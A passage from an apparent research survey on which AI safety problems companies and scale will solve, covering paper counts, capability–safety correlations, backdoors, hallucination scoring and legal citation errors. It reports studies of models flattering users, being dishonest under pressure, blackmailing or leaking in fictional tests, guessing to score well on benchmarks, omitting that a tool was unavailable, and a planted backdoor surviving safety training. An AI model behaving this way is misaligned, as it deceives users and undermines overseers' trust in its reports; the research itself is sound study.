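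| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms: building small misaligned models to study | 1 | 1% | May alarm the public and create legal risk |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Nobody is clearly to blame when several systems interact badly |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% | Little publicity value, and no relevant regulation |

The areas with the most papers mostly concern things that customers notice. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected unless governments, charities or universities supported them. They expected more work on honesty, unlearning and power-seeking, and on control if researchers outside the companies showed that it was promising. A reader later asked why they hadn't also expected control to stay neglected, since companies had published nothing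 on it and seemed to have few reasons to start. Delaney and colleagues had relied on companies having no strong reason to avoid control, which is weaker than having a reason to work on it.

Companies had also done some work on multi-agent safety, despite their 0% share of the papers counted. Google DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate, but the search did not include those papers. A low company share doesn't prove general neglect either, since the British government was already putting £59 million into one kind of safety by design.

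Safety evaluations are an exception to the usual advice about crowded areas. Companies have good reasons to develop them but also to make them easy to pass, so Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists support outside work on them however much companies do. Anderson describes how evaluation went wrong in computer security. The American government once evaluated the products it intended to rely on. Under a later European scheme, the seller paid for the evaluation and could look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over evaluations under the scheme's successor, and he found the process unsatisfactory in all of them.

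The counts are rough. Stein-Perlman (2024), in the discussion post *IAPS*, called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said the data missed about half of the company's interpretability output for the period. Delaney replied that the missing papers hadn't matched his search terms or appeared on the company's website, and that adding them would treat the companies inconsistently. Adding the five papers Conmy listed would raise interpretability's share from 24% to about 28% but wouldn't change the order of the areas.

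### How law changes the incentives

Law can create interest in a problem that customers don't ask about. According to Delaney and colleagues, work on unlearning first became popular because of privacy concerns, including the right under European data protection law to have personal data erased. Researchers have since used unlearning to try to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose AI, though standards bodies had not settled the details when Delaney and colleagues wrote. President Biden ordered companies to share safety test results for their most advanced models with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company has little reason to begin years of research to satisfy a rule that may not last.

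A duty to test gives companies a reason to study testing. Liability for harm is broader because it gives them a reason to prevent damage lawmakers didn't foresee, and the credence-goods experiment suggests that liability can work where reputation doesn't. But a poorly designed liability rule can discourage companies from studying dangerous tendencies in their models. Delaney and colleagues point out that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent for an accident if the company had already studied the tendency that caused it.

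Lawmakers are also limited by what is technically possible. China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI required its output to be "true and accurate". The final version dropped that wording, and Delaney and colleagues cite the view that lawmakers had probably realised no current system could comply. This supports Critch's claim that governments seldom demand what looks impossible. Research can also influence policy by examining incentives. Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* (2012) that his field's studies of the incentives behind cybercrime and vulnerable infrastructure had begun to affect government policy.

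### Research on products in use

Ilan Strauss and three colleagues counted company research more broadly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the three that Delaney and colleagues studied, plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

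They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks. They found that 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those unrelated to safety, dealt with high-stakes topics.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy, including hallucination and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
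| Behaviour, including sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Relative to their total output, the companies published about twice as much on accuracy as the universities. This fits the four conditions, since a paying customer often suffers from a wrong answer and may find out quickly. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer, and the companies published relatively little on it. But the numbers are small, and a keyword search misses papers that make models more accurate without using words such as "hallucination".

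Strauss and colleagues also give examples in which customers may want the feature that does the harm. Parents have sued Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. Meta later allowed explicit romantic role-play with its own chatbots. The litigation evidently didn't deter Meta, perhaps because losing users would have cost it more than the legal risk.

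### Checking the forecasts

Delaney and colleagues' forecast covered the few years after 2024, so a fair test would count company papers from 2025 and 2026 in the same eleven areas. The later count by Strauss and colleagues isn't that test, because it ends in March 2025 and uses different categories. Strauss and colleagues also found signs that companies, especially Google DeepMind, published less in 2024 than in 2023, possibly for competitive reasons. If that has continued, even an exact recount could make an area look neglected when companies are working on it without publishing.

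Delaney and colleagues expected AI systems to do much more of the safety research, and Anthropic's automated researchers have since borne that out. The faults those agents worked on included deception and power-seeking, on which the earlier count found few papers and Delaney and colleagues expected more. The recent work by Anthropic's staff and fellows on automated research, rare failures and the supervision of stronger models doesn't address interacting AI systems or safer designs, which fits the forecast that those areas would stay neglected. But these few projects are all connected with one company and the forecast covered three, so they can't confirm it. The prediction about model organisms was the least certain, because Anthropic's researchers had pioneered that work and Delaney and colleagues thought they might continue it against the company's commercial interest.

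Critch's forecasts for 2030 are even harder to test, because he judged progress against what he thought necessary rather than by counting papers. He expected preference learning, robustness and interpretability to become much less neglected, and companies were already publishing heavily on all three by 2024. He also expected fairness to be less neglected in 2030 than in 2020. Strauss and colleagues report that only academic researchers still pay attention to ethics and bias, so progress there would probably have to come from outside the companies.

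Critch predicted that by 2030 nobody would consider multi-agent reinforcement learning neglected. This is compatible with the absence of company papers on multi-agent safety, because he was scoring all research on training agents to interact, and Google DeepMind has a team for that. The field can attract plenty of commercial effort while companies do little to prevent the harm that interacting agents might cause.

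### Whether the market produced the fix

A company may fix a fault for non-commercial reasons, though people often take the fix as evidence that the market would have produced it anyway. Delaney and colleagues note that the founders of all three companies in their study were motivated in part by reducing large-scale risks from AI. They left the companies' values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of research and thought profit might become more important over time. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in their count, which may reflect its founders' concerns more than general commercial demand.

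Strauss and colleagues trace company research on alignment and evaluation to people worried about human extinction, and argue that this worry has drawn attention away from the harm that products already do. If they are right, much of the research in these counts isn't a response to customers. Askell and colleagues say that motives other than profit generally make companies more careful, so assuming that companies care only about profit gives something like a worst case. They add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make that assumption come true.

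One person choosing a project can take the help others will give as fixed, so it matters little why a company will fix a fault. It matters a great deal for advice to the whole field, because that advice can reduce the help others give. In the earlier example with problems A and B, suppose industry has a 90% chance of solving A, but only 70% without its safety-minded employees and the outside research it uses. At 90%, a team's work on A is worth 0.2, a quarter of what the same team could do on B. If everyone motivated by safety took the advice and left A, the chance would fall to 70% and the next team's work on A would be worth 0.6, three quarters of its value on B.

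Comparing companies could help to separate these causes. If firms with few safety-minded employees fix a fault as quickly as Anthropic does, the market is a more likely explanation. But a firm can also copy a published method, as companies did with RLHF. The most informative cases would be faults that a company fixed soon after customers complained, using methods its own product engineers had developed.

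## Which safety measures improve as models become more capable

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to measure which safety problems disappear as a by-product of general progress in AI. The title means misrepresenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Its results cover open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, and may not describe current systems because the strongest models are now far more capable.

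### Scoring capability

Ren and colleagues needed a single number for how capable each model was. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, language and mathematics, and turned them into a score:

1. They put the results in a matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its marks were more spread out.
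3. They found the first principal component. If each model is a point in a space with 12 axes, one for each test, this is the direction in which the points spread out most.
4. They measured how far along that direction each model lay.

If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled results, and w₁ to w₁₂ are weights that describe the direction and are the same for every model, then

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

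A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so the direction of greatest spread in the results runs roughly from weak models to strong ones. This direction accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. Scores along it ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues then compared this score with the models' results on each safety benchmark, after adjusting the benchmarks so that a higher result always meant a safer model. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures and ignores the size of the gaps between them. It is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if it is reversed, and near zero if the two orders are unrelated. For n models without ties,

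rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models, numbered 1 to 5 from least to most capable, rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 from least to most safe. Four models' safety and capability ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low, but 26 models give only a rough estimate of whether a correlation falls below that line. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. The range should be even wider, because the approximation assumes the models are independent, and eight of them were different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

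### Measures that rose and measures that fell

The table gives results for the chat models. A positive figure means that more capable models tended to score as safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, by Brier score | MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 95.5% |
| Coping with trick questions about what a text implies | ANLI | 81.5% |
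| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognising hallucinations | HaluEval | 56.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Calibration, by root mean square error | MMLU | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
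| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy questions | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

(The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on the same test, not with the capability score.)

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common measures of alignment, mostly measure how capable a model is, since people prefer cleverer answers. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions intended to help people study how to supervise superhuman AI, had a 77.7% correlation with capability.

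Safety measures on the same topic could give different results. Scores on older robustness tests, which add typing errors or reword sentences, rose with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not. Bias tests were also mixed. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, the correlation with capability was 76.8% for questions with enough information to answer and −37.3% for ambiguous ones, where a biased model would fill the gap with a stereotype.

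Calibration shows how the choice of formula can decide the result. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The Brier score measures the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. For answers given at one level of confidence, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

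Only the first of the Brier score's two parts measures calibration. Suppose model A is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while model B is 100% confident and right 95% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. B is overconfident but gets a better (lower) score of 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. Root mean square calibration error leaves out the second part and correctly ranks A as better calibrated. On two other question sets, its correlation with accuracy was 38.6% and 47.9%, so even this measure isn't clearly below the cutoff for a low correlation.

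The strong negative result for weapons knowledge follows almost directly from how WMDP is scored, because a model scores worse when it correctly answers more questions about dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking. The sycophancy result is more informative, because the more capable models repeated the user's opinion more often even though nothing about the test requires a capable model to do so.

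### Working on what scale does not solve

Ren and colleagues base their advice on the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods able to exploit growing computing power eventually overtake methods that do well with a fixed amount. They infer that safety researchers should focus less on faults that larger models will probably not have, and more on those that will persist or get worse. They consider whether greater capabilities improve safety, unlike Hendrycks and Woodside, who proposed screening safety research for whether it advances capabilities.

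They also suggest judging a new safety technique by whether it makes a safety property start to improve with scale. If companies adopt a technique that does this for jailbreak resistance, researchers can move on to other problems. They don't claim that capable models are safer overall, because the same progress that makes a model more truthful also increases its knowledge of weapons.

Their advice to move on applies only where a benchmark "meaningfully captures a desired safety property", which is a demanding condition.

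### What a high correlation can miss

A rank correlation measures only how closely two scores agree on the order of models. If five models, in order of capability, resist 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of attacks, the correlation is 100%, but the best model still fails against 95% of attacks. For this reason Ren and colleagues also looked at how steeply scores rose with capability.

Scores on a benchmark's easy questions can also improve with capability while scores on its hard ones don't. In Ren and colleagues' tests of whether models follow strict rules, the correlation between scores and capability was 57.8% for simple instructions, such as a word limit, 41.6% for basic rules in short scenarios, and 16.1% when a user tried to trick the model into breaking the rules. A company that tested only the simple instructions would conclude that larger models were solving the problem.

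Ren and colleagues' hallucination results were equally uneven. Scores on HaluEval, which asks models to spot invented content, had an 89% correlation with capability for dialogue but only 18% for question answering. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation was 72.9% if an answer had to be both true and informative, but 32.8% if it only had to be true. Since "I have no comment" counts as true, much of the improvement on the stricter measure may have come from capable models giving more informative answers rather than fewer false ones. They still concluded that hallucination benchmarks generally track capability. This is a fair warning about the benchmarks, but weaker evidence that hallucination will decline as models improve.

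Accuracy can improve with scale while honesty declines. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the two separately, testing honesty by comparing a model's answers under pressure with the beliefs it otherwise gives. Across 27 models from five families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Researchers who left "truthfulness" to industry because of TruthfulQA results would therefore also be skipping work on dishonesty, which seems to get worse with scale.

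A model's safety score can also rise because the model has become more competent, without it becoming safer. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examined language models that write plans for robots. Larger models produced safe plans more often, but mainly because more of their plans could be carried out. Suppose that half of a model's workable plans are safe. If the share of plans that work rises from 40% to 80%, the share that are both workable and safe rises from 20% to 40%, although the workable plans are no more likely to be safe. As model size increased, the safety rate rose 0.45 times as fast as planning ability, and a separate measure of safety awareness rose only 0.17 times as fast as planning ability.

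### Faults that need their own training

Ren and colleagues tested only whether safety measures improve with general capability. A low or negative correlation means that general progress won't remove a fault, but a company may still pay for a separate fix. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies had published ten papers on robustness by mid-2024, although resistance to jailbreaks didn't rise with capability. A researcher who chose to work on jailbreaks only because of the negative correlation could be joining a crowded field.

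Newer work suggests that a model's training often affects its safety more than its capability does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. A model's family and training method predicted its resistance better than its capability did. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to misuse dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 10% between models' safety and their popularity ratings on Chatbot Arena.

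*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to Ren and colleagues' work. It started with models released in 2024 and 2025, including commercial ones, and measured their capability with MMLU and GPQA. Capability correlated positively with performance on customer-service tasks (60%), negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−44%), and barely at all with resisting jailbreaks (8%). After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in models' ranks on blackmail and leaking, and more than half on jailbreaks. These shares are rough because each developer supplied only a few models, and the two knowledge tests may miss skills that matter.

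If the developer really makes this much difference, some companies already know how to make a model safer than equally capable rivals. Cost or lack of interest may be keeping the others from doing so, and more research wouldn't necessarily change that.

Safety training can also change how a property responds to scale. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most were classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. In one model family, attacks on film-review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but one spam classifier was easier to fool than another despite being over 50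 times larger. Among chat models that already had safety training, robustness increased steadily with size.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer rounds of this training to become equally robust, although each round used more computing power. Attackers kept an advantage at every model size, because when a defender doubled the computing power used for training, an attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling theirs. The advantage shrank as models grew, and might eventually reverse if the trend continues. But the training used attacks placed at the end of the text, and no model of any size learned to resist attacks at the beginning.

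*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports that the effect of model size on safety depended on the training method, based on three sizes of the Qwen3 model. With standard preference training, larger models gave harmful answers much more often. A method that introduced the training material in stages kept the rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar requests between 2% and 8% at all three sizes. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single training run.

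These experiments make "solved by scale" harder to interpret. A property may improve with model size only because someone devised a training method that larger models learn from more easily. If safety researchers had skipped robustness because they expected larger models to fix it, that method might have been developed later or not at all.

### From a correlation to a forecast

Ren and colleagues compared different models over a short period, but a researcher choosing a problem wants to know what the next few generations of models will do. Large models may come from companies that also spend more on safety, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither caused the other.

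Correlations also change as researchers add models. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −64% between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. After they expanded their main comparison to about 40 models, capability's correlation with blackmail or leaking weakened from −44% to −16%, and its correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 8% to 34%, but the uncertainty is too wide to firmly establish either change. They also used different jailbreaks and models from Ren and colleagues, so the move from Ren's negative figures to Wang's positive ones isn't good evidence that scale has begun to help.

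The relationship between truthfulness and capability has already reversed once. When TruthfulQA came out in 2021, the largest models were the least truthful, because they had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. Someone applying Ren and colleagues' rule then would have chosen to work on truthfulness because scale made it worse. By 2024, scores on the same benchmark rose with capability, even among base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

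The relationship between capability and sycophancy may be reversing too. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares large and small versions of Google's Gemini models, using a score where higher is worse. In generation 2.5, the larger model was worse, averaging 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0, the larger models were slightly better, at 1.46 against 1.53. Both sizes improved between generations, the larger by more. These results cover only one company's models, and Google may have trained the later ones differently, so they don't settle whether capability now reduces sycophancy.

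Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks instead how much effort a fault takes to fix as models grow. If N is a model's size, the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target is

effort = a × N^α

where a and α differ from one fault to another. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model, so fixing the fault takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows with N. If α is above 1, the share keeps growing.

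Canale estimated α by retraining Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters:

| Fault | Estimated α | Effort for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 7.8 times |

The sycophancy estimate was too uncertain for Canale to say whether scale helps. Scale did help with false answers and risky dispositions, but α rose towards 1 among the larger models. That can happen when a fault has a common part that is easy to fix and a rare part that quickly gets harder to fix as models grow. For example, if effort is 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.2, the first term is about 99% of the total at N = 1, but the second is more than six times the first at N = 10,000. Measurements on small models would then make the problem look much more manageable than it will be in larger ones.

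Canale also planted a backdoor in the models, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Between 128 and 256 training examples removed it when the trainer knew the trigger. When the trainer didn't know it, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. Canale is the sole author of the study, a preprint, and makes no claim about the most advanced models.

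## What industry has achieved on hallucination and reliability

Hallucination and unreliability should fit the commercial argument better than most faults, because customers run into them constantly and will pay to avoid them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucinations and the effort of checking for them. Companies have known about both faults for years, so their record by late 2026 is a good test of how much commercial pressure can fix.

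### Why training produces false statements

The most detailed account of the causes of hallucination is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

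Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. They prove that this stage tends to produce a model that states falsehoods even if the text contains none. The proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can act as a judge if it accepts the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the judge is often wrong, the model must often write falsehoods:

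share of false statements ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

When the training text never mentions a person, nothing distinguishes their right birthday from the wrong ones. The judge is therefore wrong about half the time, and the first term, which is twice that rate, is about 100%. The next term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and this stage of training pushes it towards zero. A model that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would imitate the text badly and so have a large δ.

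For facts that follow no pattern, a model's share of false answers is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from how many things appear only once in a sample. If 20 of 100 butterflies caught are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 20%.

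Other errors come from a weak model rather than a missing fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Errors like this tend to disappear as models become more capable, but reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

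A program that answers from a fixed list, uses a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues also think the model's design matters less than others suggest, since their proof applies to any system that learns to match a body of text.

The theory depends on what counts as false. An earlier version by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something Wikipedia leaves out, even if it is true. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors.

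### Why later training doesn't stop the guessing

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess when unsure because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, could still score that response lower than a fair answer that included an invented detail.

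Imagine a test with 100 questions. A model knows 60 of the answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others.

| When unsure, the model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty for errors | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guesses | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| says "I don't know" | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Without a penalty, the model that guesses ranks higher, although it told the user 30 falsehoods.

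Kalai and colleagues propose that each test should state how confident a model needs to be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

by answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, apparently a slip.) They want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring. Adding another hallucination test wouldn't be enough, because a model that admits ignorance would still lose points on all the others.

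This explanation is plausible, but it rests on arithmetic and a count of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the grading made a model guess less. If they are right, part of the commercial pressure works against a fix, because buyers compare models by their rankings and a company can climb the rankings by training its model to guess.

Letting a model search the web or a database reduces hallucination, but when the search doesn't settle the question, the grading still gives the model an incentive to guess. Searching also doesn't prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters.

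### OpenAI's own measurements

A newer model can hallucinate more than an older one. In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, as successors to o1. The *o3 and o4-mini system card*, OpenAI's safety report on the models, included results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people (reproduced in Willison 2025). o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly, o3 59% and o4-mini 36%. The "hallucination rate" was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

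These figures make most sense as shares of all the questions, because each model's figures add up to less than 100%, and the rest would be questions it declined to answer. On that reading, o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. In every 100 questions, o3 got 12 more right than o1, but it also guessed much more often and got 17 more wrong. Willison noted that OpenAI didn't seem to have published further details of the test, and he doubted that the result deserved its headlines.

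OpenAI reported improvements after that, with one setback. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were false, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 also gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports a later comparison of versions that reason before answering:

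| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 has a hallucination rate of 9.6% in one report and 1.1% in the other, so the figure evidently depends heavily on the version and the test. It also depends on whether the company counts claims or answers. If an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being false, about 8% of answers will contain a false claim.

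OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model it released in 2026, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance. Claimer's *Public evidence library* warns that such results depend on the choice of questions, and OpenAI chose these questions itself.

The newest figures have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, its flagship model, makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, so it warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. A test built from old models' mistakes also favours new models. If two models are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, the one whose mistakes were used to build the test will do worse on it.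 Some of Astra's advantage could come from this effect if the test included Sol's own errors. The effect would more easily explain OpenAI's finding that Astra seldom repeats the reported error than its finding that Astra makes fewer errors of any kind.

OpenAI also gave both models tasks that normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention in its final message that search was unavailable ten times as often as Astra did. This test is closer to what Kalai and colleagues want, since the model has to report what it couldn't find out.

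### Knowing more and guessing less

Current models look worse in independent tests. One such test is *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues recommend this scoring when a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident.

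The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. The rest were wrong at least as often as they were right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13. The top score rose to 33 by April 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and to 44 by September (GPT-6 Astra).

On AA-Omniscience, subtracting a model's score from its percentage of right answers gives the percentage it got wrong. The table does this for two models and adds the PersonQA results, along with results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The Mythos Preview figures come from Anthropic's system card, as reported in hugobowne's notes, *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The tests differ in difficulty, so the table can't be used to rank models across them.

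| Model and test | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions it failed to get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3, PersonQA | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% | 73% |
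| Claude Mythos Preview, multilingual test | 33% | 12% | 55% | 27% | 18% |

The last column shows how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate, while OpenAI used the same term for something closer to the "wrong" column. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers in September, but when it lacked the right answer, it still gave a wrong one roughly three times in four. It was wrong less often than GPT-5.5 mostly because it had more right answers, rather than because it more often admitted when it lacked one.

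GPT-6 Astra seems to be more cautious. It wasn't among the three settings with the most right answers, and the third of those got 65% right, so its score of 44 means that it was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions. This is an improvement on April, when the model with the most right answers was wrong on 37%.

Caution alone is easy to achieve and not very useful. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that refused every question would score 0%. Mythos Preview avoided most errors on the multilingual test by answering "unsure" to more than half the questions. Companies that sell general chatbots have a reason not to go that far, because customers also dislike a product that keeps saying it doesn't know.

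Companies have therefore substantially reduced hallucination but not eliminated it. Artificial Analysis has included AA-Omniscience among the tests behind its overall ranking of models, which is a step towards the change Kalai and colleagues asked for. If buyers pay attention to that ranking, competition could begin to favour models that abstain when uncertain.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have strong reasons to demand accuracy, since judges fine or suspend those who cite cases that don't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about such material from as early as *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case of June 2023. It contained 1,545 cases worldwide by 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

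Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counted the American decisions in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Vaquill sells AI tools for lawyers, but anyone can repeat the count because Charlotin publishes his data. Other counts may use different definitions. In February 2026, a federal appeals court cited Charlotin for a total of 239 American cases involving lawyers.

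The number of recorded cases could rise even if models invent citations less often than they used to. If lawyers use chatbots three times as often and the models invent cases half as often, courts will still see 50% more inventions. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for them. But the database includes only false citations that a court dealt with, so the true number is necessarily larger, according to Charlotin.

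Lawyers could prevent most of this by looking up each case, and courts have tried to make them. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Specialist products don't fully solve it either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Current tools may do better, but companies were selling products with those error rates despite a strong commercial incentive to make them reliable.

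A false citation is at least easy to check. The database will miss most of the real cases that chatbots have misread.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

Tests of AI agents usually report how often an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, argue that this leaves out much of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They divide it into four parts:

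- Consistency: does the agent do the same thing, at a similar cost, when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it cope when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how much harm does it do when that happens?

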